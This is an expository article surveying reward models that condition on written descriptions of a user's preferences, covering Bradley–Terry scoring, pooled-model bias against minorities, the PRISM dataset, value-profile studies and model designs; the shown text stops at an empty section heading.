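# Reward models conditioned on written descriptions of a user's preferences

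## Why a reward model needs to know whose preferences it predicts

A reward model is a program that scores a candidate answer to a prompt, and the score is meant to reflect how much a person would prefer that answer. Developers of AI assistants use these scores to train and steer language models, the systems behind chatbots, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. Most reward models have no information about the person choosing. A newer kind also takes a written description of that person, such as a few sentences they wrote about what they value or a summary that another language model wrote from their earlier conversations. It can then give the same answer different scores for different people. In principle, it can even score answers for someone whose choices were not used to train it.

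### Learning a score from pairs of answers

Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes its three basic steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that it writes answers the reward model scores highly. Current systems also go through other kinds of training, but RLHF is still the main way developers fit them to human preferences.

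The standard example is the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They built the reward model by taking a language model, removing the final layer, which produces the next word, and training the rest to output a single number.

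Getting from pairs to numbers takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and two answers A and B, with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it gives the chance that a person prefers A as

P(A preferred to B | x) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a coin flip. A lead of 1 point means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points about 95%. Only the gap matters: adding ten points to every answer changes no prediction. Read backwards, the gap is the logarithm of the odds that a person will prefer A.

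Training consists of adjusting the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is about 0.05 when the preferred answer scores 3 points higher than the other answer, and about 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower. Reducing the total loss over many thousands of pairs makes the scores match the choices more closely.

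The finished reward model has two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the score only approximates human judgement and optimizing hard for it can produce answers that score well without being good. The second use, best-of-N sampling, doesn't change the language model. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the one with the highest score. In both uses, mistakes in the reward model's ranking affect what the user reads.

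### What a single score does to people who disagree

Suppose that a prompt has two correct answers, one short and one long. Seventy percent of users always prefer the short one, and 30% always prefer the long one. A pooled model, trained on everyone's choices with no information about who made them, has to settle on one gap Δ between the short answer's score and the long answer's. Its average loss is

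L(Δ) = −0.7 log σ(Δ) − 0.3 log(1 − σ(Δ)).

The slope of this curve is σ(Δ) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = 0.7, or Δ = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The pooled model therefore ranks the short answer first for everybody. This ranking is correct for the majority, but best-of-two sampling would give everyone in the minority the answer they like less. Neither more data from the same population nor a larger network would help, because 0.85 is already the best possible fit to choices that aren't labeled by person.

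Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, prove in general that the probability a pooled Bradley–Terry model assigns to a choice equals the share of people who made it. They also show that the model always fits the minority worse than the majority, and that its fit to the minority worsens as the majority grows. In the example, the model predicts a 0.7 chance of choosing the short answer, which is 0.3 below the majority's true value of 1 and 0.7 above the minority's true value of 0. With a 90/10 split, the errors would be 0.1 and 0.9.

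Li and colleagues call this majority voting, which is a fair name for a single pair of answers but can be misleading when a prompt has three or more. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that, given unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly, a pooled model orders answers by their Borda count, which ranks each option by its average vote share in head-to-head contests with the others. Suppose 60% of users rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of users against both B and C, so its average is 60%. B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, so its average is 70%. The pooled model therefore ranks B first even though most users prefer A, so pooling can work against a majority as well as a minority.

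Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the problem to hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the model's input. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot has mostly well-off customers. Most of them say they don't want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who depended on it.

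The 70/30 example assumes that each user's tastes are stable. If every user instead picked the short answer 70% of the time and the long one otherwise, depending on mood or attention, the pooled, anonymous choices would look exactly the same and give the same gap of 0.85. But the pooled model would then be right about everyone, and there would be no minority to serve. Information about the user is useful only to the extent that disagreement comes from lasting differences between people.

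Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors and gave them detailed instructions, yet the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the contractors predicted those contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining fifth's with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that a pooled model works well for new people who resemble the original contractors, but it is much weaker evidence about a worldwide user base. Ouyang and colleagues themselves wrote that no system could match everyone's preferences at once, and proposed models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups.

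### Adding the user to the score

Conditioning means giving the reward model one more input. Write z for whatever represents the user. The score becomes r(prompt, answer | z), and the Bradley–Terry formula keeps its shape:

P(A preferred to B | x, z) = σ(r(x, A | z) − r(x, B | z)).

*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also defines the personalized reward as a function of prompt, answer and user. In the running example, let z record whether someone likes brevity. The model can then learn a positive gap for one value of z and a negative gap for the other, instead of fitting a single gap to both the 70% and the 30%. If people choose according to their taste 95% of the time, the two gaps settle at about +2.94 and −2.94, and the model ranks the pair correctly for both groups.

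The pooled arithmetic still applies within each value of z, because the model fits the vote share among users with the same z. A z therefore helps only as far as it separates people who would choose differently. If z records only that the user is a nurse, and nurses split 70/30 like everyone else, the reward gap goes back to 0.85 and the model serves the minority of nurses no better than before.

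Researchers have given z four main forms. The simplest is an ID number linked to a learned user vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts until it fits that user's choices. Li and colleagues build theirs from a part common to all users plus a personal offset for each known one, and let the system read text about the user as well. (They train the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model, but the treatment of users is the same.)

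Such an ID doesn't help with an unseen user, because only a person's own comparisons can change her offset during training, and a new user has made none. The ID number is also uninformative, since user 1,501 is no more like user 1,500 than like anyone else. Li and colleagues use only the common part for unknown users, which is sensible, but without any text about a new user, the model again treats her as a generic user.

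A second option is to compute the vector from a few of the newcomer's choices, without retraining the model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) treats each person's reward as a weighted mix of base reward functions that all users share, and infers the weights from 10 responses. This works for new people once they have answered some questions or have a record of choices. How well such vectors compare with text descriptions is disputed.

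The third form uses no vector and puts the user's raw history, including past prompts and choices, in the model's input. No information is lost to compression, but the input is long and takes more compute to process, and the model has to find the few relevant signals itself.

The fourth is a written description. In *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) have a language model write one from the user's past conversations; a user can also write her own. A description could help the model predict the preferences of users it hasn't seen, because words, unlike ID numbers, mean the same thing from one person to the next. A model that has learned from many users what "keep it brief" implies for their choices can apply this to a new user who writes something similar. Testing whether it does so reliably requires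 choices from many people and a text about each person, which ordinary preference datasets lack.

### The PRISM dataset

Most of the evidence from real people comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited its 1,500 English-speaking participants through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, in November and December 2023. The participants were born in 75 countries. The UK and US samples were roughly matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity, and 33 smaller national studies covered the rest of the world.

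Each participant first filled in a survey with demographic questions and two free-text questions. The first was for a self-description, in which participants wrote about their "values, core beliefs, guiding principles in life" or whatever else mattered to them, such as the qualities they look for in friends. The second was for a text named the system string in the dataset, in which they wrote how they would instruct an AI to behave, including what traits it should always show, what it should avoid, and how it should adapt to different settings.

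In the survey, people also used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important it was that an AI be factual, helpful, well written, safe, creative, open to several viewpoints, in line with their own values, and personalized. Ratings varied much more on some sliders than on others. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a reanalysis of PRISM, reports a mean of 89.6 and a standard deviation of 14.3 for helpfulness, compared with 54.2 and 26.3 for matching one's values. Nearly everyone wants a helpful assistant, so a high helpfulness rating does little to distinguish one person's preferences from another's.

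Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to hold conversations with language models. The instructions called for six conversations each: two on any subject, two on something important to the participant, and two on something controversial where the participant lived. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered the opening prompt. The participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. The top-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to score at each turn. The study collected 8,011 conversations with 68,371 scored replies. Four scored answers to one prompt yield up to six pairs for Bradley–Terry training, and each pair links back to the participant's survey and two texts.

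This link lets researchers compare what people say they want with what they score highly. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, how well the two match depends on how one measures the qualities people name. The scores alone show how much opinions differ. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice in an opening round, compared with 25% for a random pick among four.

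PRISM's limits also affect everything built on it. Its participants are disproportionately White, Western and educated, and the instructions steered them towards values and controversial topics, where people disagree most. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so the data can show little of any preference for long answers. The median participant held only six conversations, which is very little data for fitting a vector to one person.

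## What a description of a user can contain and how much it tells

A description can be any text about the user, and researchers have tried very different kinds. An invented user, Ines, illustrates the differences. She is 52, teaches chemistry in Porto and looks after her father, who recently had a stroke. She asks an assistant: "My father wants to start driving again. How do I talk him out of it?" In four sentences, Answer A suggests what she could say and recommends a driving assessment. Answer B is a full page on the medical risks, her father's need for independence, and whether she should be talking him out of it at all.

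### Kinds of description

| Kind of text | A line about Ines | What it helps to predict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | "Woman, 52, Portuguese, university degree" | Opinions that vary with age, country or education | Whether she prefers A or B |
| Persona | "Ines teaches chemistry, sings in a choir and cares for her father" | Which subjects matter to her and what she already knows | What she wants from an answer |
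| Self-description | "I value honesty and independence, and I hate being patronized" | Tone, and some of the content | Which value gives way when they conflict |
| Instructions about style | "Start with the answer. No pep talks" | A preference for A's form | What the answer should recommend |
| Weighted attributes | "Factual 95, concise 80, open to several viewpoints 40" | The order of her priorities | How short "concise" is, and whether her 80 equals another user's 80 |
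| Value profile | "Puts family duty above convenience; trusts experts" | Her likely judgements on new questions | Format and length, and whether the profile is right |
| Rubric for this question | "Gives a concrete next step (weight 3); respects her father (2); under 150 words (1)" | The scores of A and B | Every other question |

Demographic facts and most personas contain no preferences, so a reward model has to use patterns among other people to infer that, for example, a 52-year-old teacher prefers answer A. The other kinds of description state preferences, but some are more specific than others. Valuing independence is relevant to thousands of questions but rarely determines which answer the user prefers. A rubric can be specific enough to determine the preferred answer to one question, but then it doesn't help with the next.

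Researchers use these names loosely. Some call a long enough list of demographic facts a persona. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, use "value profile" to mean a free-form list of beliefs that a language model infers from someone's past ratings. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, use it to mean a set of scores on 19 standard values from a psychological questionnaire, which they then put into words.

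Real descriptions often mix several of the kinds in the table. The 1,500 user profiles in *PersonaLens* (2025), a test set for personalized assistants, combine demographic facts, preferences and summaries of past interactions. PRISM's survey also yields several kinds for each participant. *Textual User Taste* (2026) describes a recommender system for music, podcasts and audiobooks that keeps the user's own note ("more jazz") separate from her observed behaviour, so that the model writing the profile can distinguish stated preferences from inferred ones.

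The same preference can also be easy or hard to put into a description, depending on how the user expresses it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, with each preference expressed in three ways. The user states it in a sentence, accepts or rejects options that the assistant offers, or mentions it in passing during a conversation about something else. Only the stated sentence could serve as a description as it stands. The other two are conversation history, and a person or a model has to extract the preference from them.

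### Measuring what a description is worth

A description is useful to a reward model if the model predicts the user's choices better with it than without it. The Bradley–Terry loss is the natural measure of this improvement. The comparison has to use choices that the model did not train on, since a model can memorize its training data.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this comparison into a formal quantity. Let Y be the thing to predict and X some information about it. Let V, the predictive family, be the set of predictors that one is able to use, such as every model obtainable by fine-tuning a certain language model. Each predictor f turns x into probabilities for the possible values of Y. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach:

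H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)].

H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity when the predictor receives no information. Predictive V-information is the difference between the two:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information becomes Shannon's mutual information, the classical measure of how much one variable reveals about another. With a limited V, the two measures can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense it holds as much information as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a language model can do almost nothing with it. Decrypting the message creates usable information. In Shannon's theory, processing can't add information, so a profile written only from Ines's past ratings can hold at most as much information as the ratings themselves.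 But the profile can contain more V-information than the ratings if it spells out a pattern that the predictor would have missed. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about derived features in general, which add no new information but can make existing information easier to use.

A reward model always sees the prompt and the answers, so the quantity of interest is what a description adds to them. *Conditional probing* (2021) had already measured usable information beyond a baseline input, and Sorensen and colleagues apply the idea to people who rate things:

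I_V(description → rating | item) = H_V(rating | ∅, item) − H_V(rating | description, item).

Suppose a model predicts a user's choices between two answers with a held-out loss of 0.65 when given no information about the user, 0.58 when given a profile, and 0.55 when given the user's past choices, from which a language model wrote the profile. The past choices reduce the loss by 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10 nats (the unit of information when using natural logarithms), and the profile reduces it by 0.65 − 0.58 = 0.07 nats. The profile therefore keeps 0.07/0.10 = 70% of the usable information in the past choices.

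A profile can keep most of the usable information and still leave most choices hard to predict. A loss of 0.65 means that the model typically gives the actual choice a probability of about 52%, compared with 50% for a coin flip, which has a loss of 0.69. The profile raises the model's probability to 56%, and the past choices raise it to 58%.

### The value-profile study

Sorensen and colleagues built a system from two language models, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads some of a person's ratings and writes a bulleted list of values or beliefs the person may have. They prompt it to list general beliefs that would apply to other situations, and allow it to be "speculative as long as you are exhaustive". The decoder, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, reads the list and a new item and gives a probability for each possible rating.

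Only the decoder was trained. The encoder was kept frozen, partly because the encoder already worked well with a prompt and partly to keep the profiles readable. An encoder trained to lower the decoder's loss might learn to put information into odd wordings that only the decoder can use.

For each person, they gave a random part of the ratings to the encoder and used the rest as prediction targets. They also split the people in half, trained the decoder on one half and measured its loss on the other, repeating this over five random splits. The decoder was therefore tested on people it had not seen in training, but who had some ratings on record. They trained a separate decoder for each of four conditions: no information about the person, demographic facts, profiles, and up to 32 of the person's own ratings as examples.

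The six datasets are PRISM, a US opinion survey (OpinionQA), and datasets on hate speech, the toxicity of chatbot conversations (DICES), moral judgements (ValuePrism) and UK political opinions (Habermas). The table gives the loss without any information about the person and how much each kind of information reduced it, in nats. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the profiles.

| Dataset | Loss with no information | Gain from demographics | Gain from profile | Gain from examples | Share the profile keeps |
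|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 0.987 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hate speech | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES | 0.668 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism | 0.852 | – | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |
| Habermas | 1.838 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 52% |
| PRISM | 0.684 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 220% |

On the four large datasets, which have more than 30,000 ratings each, examples helped most. Profiles came second, providing over 70% of the benefit of examples. Demographics helped least wherever they were available, except in OpinionQA. In OpinionQA, a profile helped about as much as eight of the person's own answers.

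Several details affect how much can be concluded from the 70% figure. ValuePrism, the dataset with the highest figure, contains no individual people. Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty in it as a separate "rater", so the encoder only had to infer a single principle from verdicts based on it. In the three large datasets with human raters, even the examples reduced the loss by only 14% to 16%, and the profiles reduced it by 10% to 12%. Some of the remaining loss must come from the raters' inconsistency and some from the decoder's limits.

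The comparison may also favour profiles. Sorensen and colleagues write that the profiles and the fullest example setting draw on the same ratings, but according to their reproducibility notes, the encoder receives every rating set aside for it, while the decoder receives at most a fixed number. In DICES, each rater gave about 400 ratings, and the fullest example setting used 16. If the notes are right, a typical DICES rater's profile summarizes far more ratings than the example setting includes.

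The 70% figure depends heavily on which model writes the profile. On hate speech, the share of information kept rose from 18% with the smallest encoder to 33% with a larger one and 76% with Gemini. On DICES, the two smaller encoders wrote profiles that made predictions worse than having no information. In theory V-information can't be negative, because the best predictor could ignore a useless text, but a decoder trained on limited data doesn't always learn to ignore it. These models are all from 2024, so newer ones might well keep more than 70%.

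### When demographics are enough

OpinionQA is the one dataset where demographic facts beat profiles, and most of their advantage comes from political ideology. Ideology alone was worth 0.091 nats and party 0.069, compared with 0.004 for race and 0.002 for sex. The survey asks about political opinions, and stated ideology is closer to a summary of those opinions than to a fact like age. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) reports a similar split. Facts about the raters explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variance in their ratings in ten datasets of subjective judgements, but over 70% of the variance in a US election survey.

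Demographics can also fill gaps in a profile. In OpinionQA, a profile and demographics together provided 0.158 nats, as much as 32 examples. *ExpertIVS* (2026), which simulates respondents to the World Values Survey, reports that demographics become largely redundant once the model reads a narrative that directly covers the person's values. The two results are compatible if demographics mainly supply evidence about values that the text lacks. It is hard to say which demographic fact would help with Ines's question about her father in the way that ideology helps with a political survey.

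### How many different profiles people need

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether each person needs a separate profile. They took 100 profiles at random and had the decoder predict ratings with each one. They then searched for the set of two, four or eight profiles that gave the lowest total loss when each person got the profile that best fitted their ratings. People who shared a profile formed a cluster. New people joined a cluster in the same way, so this method also needs a few ratings from each of them.

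In OpinionQA and DICES, two shared profiles kept more than half of the usable information. Eight kept 77% in OpinionQA and 93% in DICES, more than individual profiles did. This is probably because the clustering checks each candidate profile against a person's actual ratings, while the encoder writes one profile without testing it. The DICES clusters differ mainly in how readily people call something toxic. One of the two profiles begins with "High tolerance for offensive language", and the other begins with a strong reaction to hostility. For such a task, a long individual profile may do little more than place someone on a scale from lenient to strict.

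Eight clusters kept much less on the other two large datasets, 46% for hate speech and 23% for ValuePrism. Sorensen and colleagues could not tell whether disagreement in these datasets has more dimensions or whether their search missed the best clusters.

The clusters also predicted ratings better than the best grouping by a single demographic attribute, while using no more groups. In OpinionQA they nearly matched the division between liberals and conservatives, though the encoder's input didn't include anyone's politics. In DICES, people of different countries, ages, genders, races and education levels were spread almost evenly across the clusters.

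### The result on PRISM

PRISM is the only one of the six datasets in which people choose between chatbot answers, so it is the closest to a reward model's task. It is also one of the two noisiest. Sorensen and colleagues took the first turn of each conversation and paired the participant's chosen answer with the next highest-rated one, which makes the choices close. Without information about the person, the decoder's loss was 0.684, barely better than chance.

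Profiles lowered the loss to 0.665 and examples lowered it to 0.676, so the profiles "keep" 220% of the information. A summary can in principle be more useful than the record behind it, but this ratio means very little because it divides by the examples' gain, which was only 0.009, and each loss has a margin of error of 0.006 to 0.008. Training on PRISM was also unstable. Telling the decoder about participants' indirect use of language models raised the average loss by 0.149, over seven times the amount by which the profiles lowered it. For this reason, Sorensen and colleagues base their conclusions on the large datasets. The "demographics" for PRISM also include participants' self-descriptions and instructions to the AI, so the 0.005 in the table doesn't measure the effect of demographics alone. The figure of over 70% thus applies to opinions, moral judgements and offensive speech, and there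 is no reliable equivalent for choices between a chatbot's answers.

### Summaries compared with the reviews behind them

Research on recommendations also compares a summary with the record behind it. In *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, Ryu and Yanaka (2025) gave language models, with no additional training, five of a person's earlier reviews and asked them to predict how that person would rate a new film, recipe or book. Adding the text of the reviews to the earlier scores improved the ranking of predictions for all eight models on all three datasets, and it helped even when the earlier films were unlike the new one. Replacing the reviews with other people's made predictions worse, which suggests that the models were using what each person had written.

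They then had two of the models compress the five reviews into a self-description of at most 300 characters, beginning with "I like". Predictions from this text alone were significantly worse than predictions from the reviews and scores. Adding it to the reviews helped one model on films and made predictions worse in the other cases. In one of their examples, the summary mentions a liking for simple, adaptable comfort food but omits the user's complaint that a steak marinated in whiskey tasted only of whiskey.

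This test put summaries at a greater disadvantage than the value-profile study did. A set of five film reviews averages nearly 3,800 characters, and the summary had to fit into less than a tenth of that space. The summary-only condition also left out the person's past scores, which show whether she rates generously, and no model had been trained to predict from summaries. Ryu and Yanaka had no self-descriptions from the reviewers, who might have mentioned other things. Their result shows that a short, generic summary loses a lot. It doesn't show how much a longer summary would lose, or one from a summarizer trained to help a reward model, as in the work of Nam and colleagues. The result agrees with what Sorensen and colleagues found on their large datasets, where the record itself predicted better than a text written from it.

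### What words fail to carry

People can only write down the tastes they are aware of. Ines might reliably prefer answers that open by acknowledging her worry, and still write "no pep talks" because she has never noticed the pattern. An inferred description could include this preference, but only if the encoder is designed to extract it. Sorensen and colleagues' encoder extracted values and beliefs. When they tried to predict the written reasons that people in the Habermas dataset gave for their opinions, examples helped, but profiles and demographics made no significant difference. Part of the explanation may be that a list of beliefs leaves out style, such as some people's habit of starting every justification with the same phrase or always writing briefly. The Habermas dataset is also the smallest of the six, so the decoder may have had too little training data.

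A short phrase can be more informative than examples when it captures what drives someone's judgements. In ValuePrism, the true name of the value, right or duty gave 0.358 nats, compared with 0.305 for 32 examples. But a phrase completely defines each "rater" in that dataset, and no phrase does this for Ines. Several values could explain the same set of her ratings, so the encoder can only estimate which apply.

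Users can more easily describe which qualities they like than how strongly they like each one. Suppose a user's reward for an answer is a × brevity + b × completeness, answer A scores 1 for brevity and 0 for completeness, and answer B scores the reverse. If Ines has a = 2 and b = 1, A leads by 1 point and she chooses it 73% of the time, while a user with a = 1 and b = 2 chooses it 27% of the time. Both could truthfully write "I like short, complete answers". Their choice depends on how much completeness each would give up for brevity, and few people could state that rate.

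Numbers and graded labels preserve some information about how strong a preference is. Poole and Jahanbakhsh convert each questionnaire score into one of several labels, from "Strongly prioritizes" to "Much lower priority". Strength can also be inferred from behaviour. *SimInter* (2026) describes a way to simulate users for testing and developing conversational film recommenders. A language model fills in part of each simulated user's profile from an interview, but it is instructed not to judge from the conversation how picky the user is. A fixed rule sets the pickiness score from the user's rejection rate instead. A rate of 40% or more gives the top score of 5, and 25% to 40% gives a 4. This still loses detail, since users with rates of 26% and 39% get the same score.

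Preferences also change with the situation. Ines may want four sentences about a recipe and a full page about her father's health, but her instruction to start with the answer applies equally to both. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) gives its invented users a history of life events because circumstances can alter what people prefer. A description that Ines wrote before her father's stroke might serve her badly afterwards. A preference may also apply to subjects other than the one the user was discussing. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a user says they dislike jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The statement about jazz is clear, but the model has to recognize that it bears on a question about travel.

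One remedy is to select the relevant part of a description for each question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh have a language model rate each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1, then multiply that rating by the user's score for the value, measured against her own average. They keep the two values with the highest products. If Ines scores +1.2 on protecting nature and +0.9 on caring for those close to her, the question about driving gives products of 0 and 0.9, so her stronger value is dropped. On 1,501 invented dilemmas and 152 real questionnaire profiles, the values expressed in the answers matched the user's priorities better when the answers were written with the selected values than with the whole profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh state that they were not trying to predict users' choices, so people might still have preferred other answers.

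Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, predicted people's verdicts on a Reddit forum where members rule on whether someone behaved badly. Their model was right 71.4% of the time when given the five of a member's past comments most similar to the new case, compared with 67.1% for five random comments and 68.8% for the thirty most similar. About 70% of all verdicts clear the person who asked, so a model that always predicted that verdict would be nearly as accurate. The five most similar comments also gave the highest F1 score (62.6, against 58.1 and 59.2), which is harder to raise by always predicting the more common verdict. Restricting the comments to particular kinds of personal disclosure, such as demographics or attitudes, gave no improvement over sampling from all of them.

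## How a reward model uses a description to score an answer

Suppose Ines has written two lines about herself: "I value honesty and independence. Start with the answer, no pep talks." A reward model must use this description to score the short Answer A and the full-page Answer B to her question about her father's driving. Researchers have built such models in three main ways. Some put the description in the model's input, some convert it into a list of numbers and combine that with a representation of the answer, and some have a language model turn it into a scoring sheet for the question.

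### Placing the description in the input

The simplest design uses an ordinary scalar reward model, which outputs one number for each answer. The developer joins the description, the question and Answer A into a single text, which the model scores at, say, 1.4. The same text with Answer B in place of A scores 0.2. The gap of 1.2 means that Ines has a 77% chance of preferring A. Another user, Rui, wrote "I want the full reasoning before I decide anything". With that description, the same two answers might score 0.1 and 1.6, which means that Rui has an 18% chance of preferring A.

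Each training example contains a question, a description, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training uses the usual Bradley–Terry loss, except that both answers' scores depend on the description.

The model processes the whole text together, so a preference such as "no pep talks" can affect how it treats a particular sentence in the answer. The drawback is the extra compute, because the model has to process every answer again for each new user.

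Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, trained a model of this kind with 7 billion parameters. Their "context" can be any text that makes a choice less ambiguous, including a user profile. They also show that the model's error has two possible sources. Let Δ be the true gap between the user's rewards for two answers, Δ̂(c) the gap the model predicts from a fully accurate context c, and Δ̂(ĉ) the gap it predicts from the text it really has. Then

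|Δ − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|.

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even with a perfect description, and the second is the error caused by the description's faults. If Ines's true gap is 2.0, and the model would predict 1.5 from an ideal description but predicts 0.5 from her two lines, the terms are 0.5 and 1.0. Training a better reward model would mainly reduce the first term, while reducing the second requires a better description.

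### Turning the description into numbers

In the embedding design, a separate model converts only the description into a text embedding e, a list of numbers that represents the description's meaning. The reward model converts the question and the answer into another list, h. A final step combines e and h into a score.

The way they are combined matters a great deal. Suppose the developer puts the lists side by side and applies one linear layer, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The score is then r = w·h + v·e. Since e is the same for both answers, the gap is

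r_A − r_B = w·h_A + v·e − w·h_B − v·e = w·(h_A − h_B).

If a reward model scores an answer by adding one term for the description vector e and another for the answer vector h, the description raises or lowers every answer's score equally, so every user gets the same ranking. The model therefore needs a step in which e changes the effect of h, such as a nonlinear network or a product r = eᵀMh, where M is a matrix fitted in training. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, brevity and thoroughness, and M leaves the numbers unchanged. If Ines has e = (0.9, 0.1), answer A is (1, 0) and answer B is (0, 1), then A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.1. For Rui, with e = (0.1, 0.9), the order reverses.

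This vector comes from text, so unlike a vector fitted to someone's choices, it's available immediately for a new user. The ranker in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses a content profile and no preference labels, whereas the personalized reward models in its comparison need labeled pairs from the user. The embedding design also saves compute, since a system can store e for each user and reuse h for everyone who might see the same answer. But the embedding model compresses the description without using the question, so it may lose the one phrase that matters. General-purpose embeddings may also place "I like long answers" close to "I dislike long answers", because the two sentences share a subject and most of their words.

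### Why training needs people who disagree

Giving the model a description doesn't guarantee that it will use it. If everyone prefers the same answer in every training pair, the model can predict all the choices from the answers alone. More generally, if a share p of users prefers one answer, the lowest possible loss without information about the user is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

and no description can reduce the loss by more than this. The limit is 0.69 nats when users split evenly, 0.61 when they split 70/30, 0.20 when they split 95/5, and zero when they all agree. If nine pairs in ten are unanimous and the tenth splits evenly, a perfect description lowers the average loss by at most 0.07 nats. Training will then mostly teach the model what everyone likes.

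A direct way to keep a reward model from ignoring the description is to train it on the same two answers twice, with descriptions that reverse the preference. A model that ignores the description predicts the same score gap Δ both times, so its combined loss is −log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ). This loss is at least 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39, and the model can only get below that by using the description.

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of this kind, with more than 20,000 examples written by GPT-4 Turbo. In one pair, two students ask for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one for a nutrition class and the other for a business competition, so they should prefer different essays. Without the context, every model chose correctly about half the time. With a one-sentence criterion, the reward model they started from chose correctly 86.7% of the time before training and 98.5% after. On Preference Bench,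 an older dataset with a context for each pair, the same starting model scored 89.4% without the context and 91.5% with it, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model uses the context.

They also tested models with a context that asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor answers higher. A model that followed it would mostly disagree with people's original choices. Llama 3 Instruct, with 8 billion parameters, still agreed with 69.8% of choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The model trained on reversals agreed with 51.8%, so even this training didn't fully stop it from rating answers by general quality.

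Real data rarely contain such reversals. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so two people seldom judged the same pair of answers. A model trained on PRISM has to learn about disagreement indirectly, from different people's choices on similar questions.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to make pairs of answers that differ only in how well they suit the person asking. They took questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset based on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, in which each question comes with criteria drawn from the asker's account of what they needed. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. Annotators rated how well the answers fit the criteria, giving the first group about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

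If the preferences were purely personal, a model with no information about the asker would be right half the time. The best one, Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers, reached 72% to 76%, depending on the subject area. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal criteria and what people generally like. Their ratings support this explanation, since the answers that met the criteria also scored higher for helpfulness, about 4.9 compared with 4.3 to 4.6. A personalized model's accuracy on such a test should therefore be compared with its accuracy without the description, not with 50%.

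### From written rules to written people

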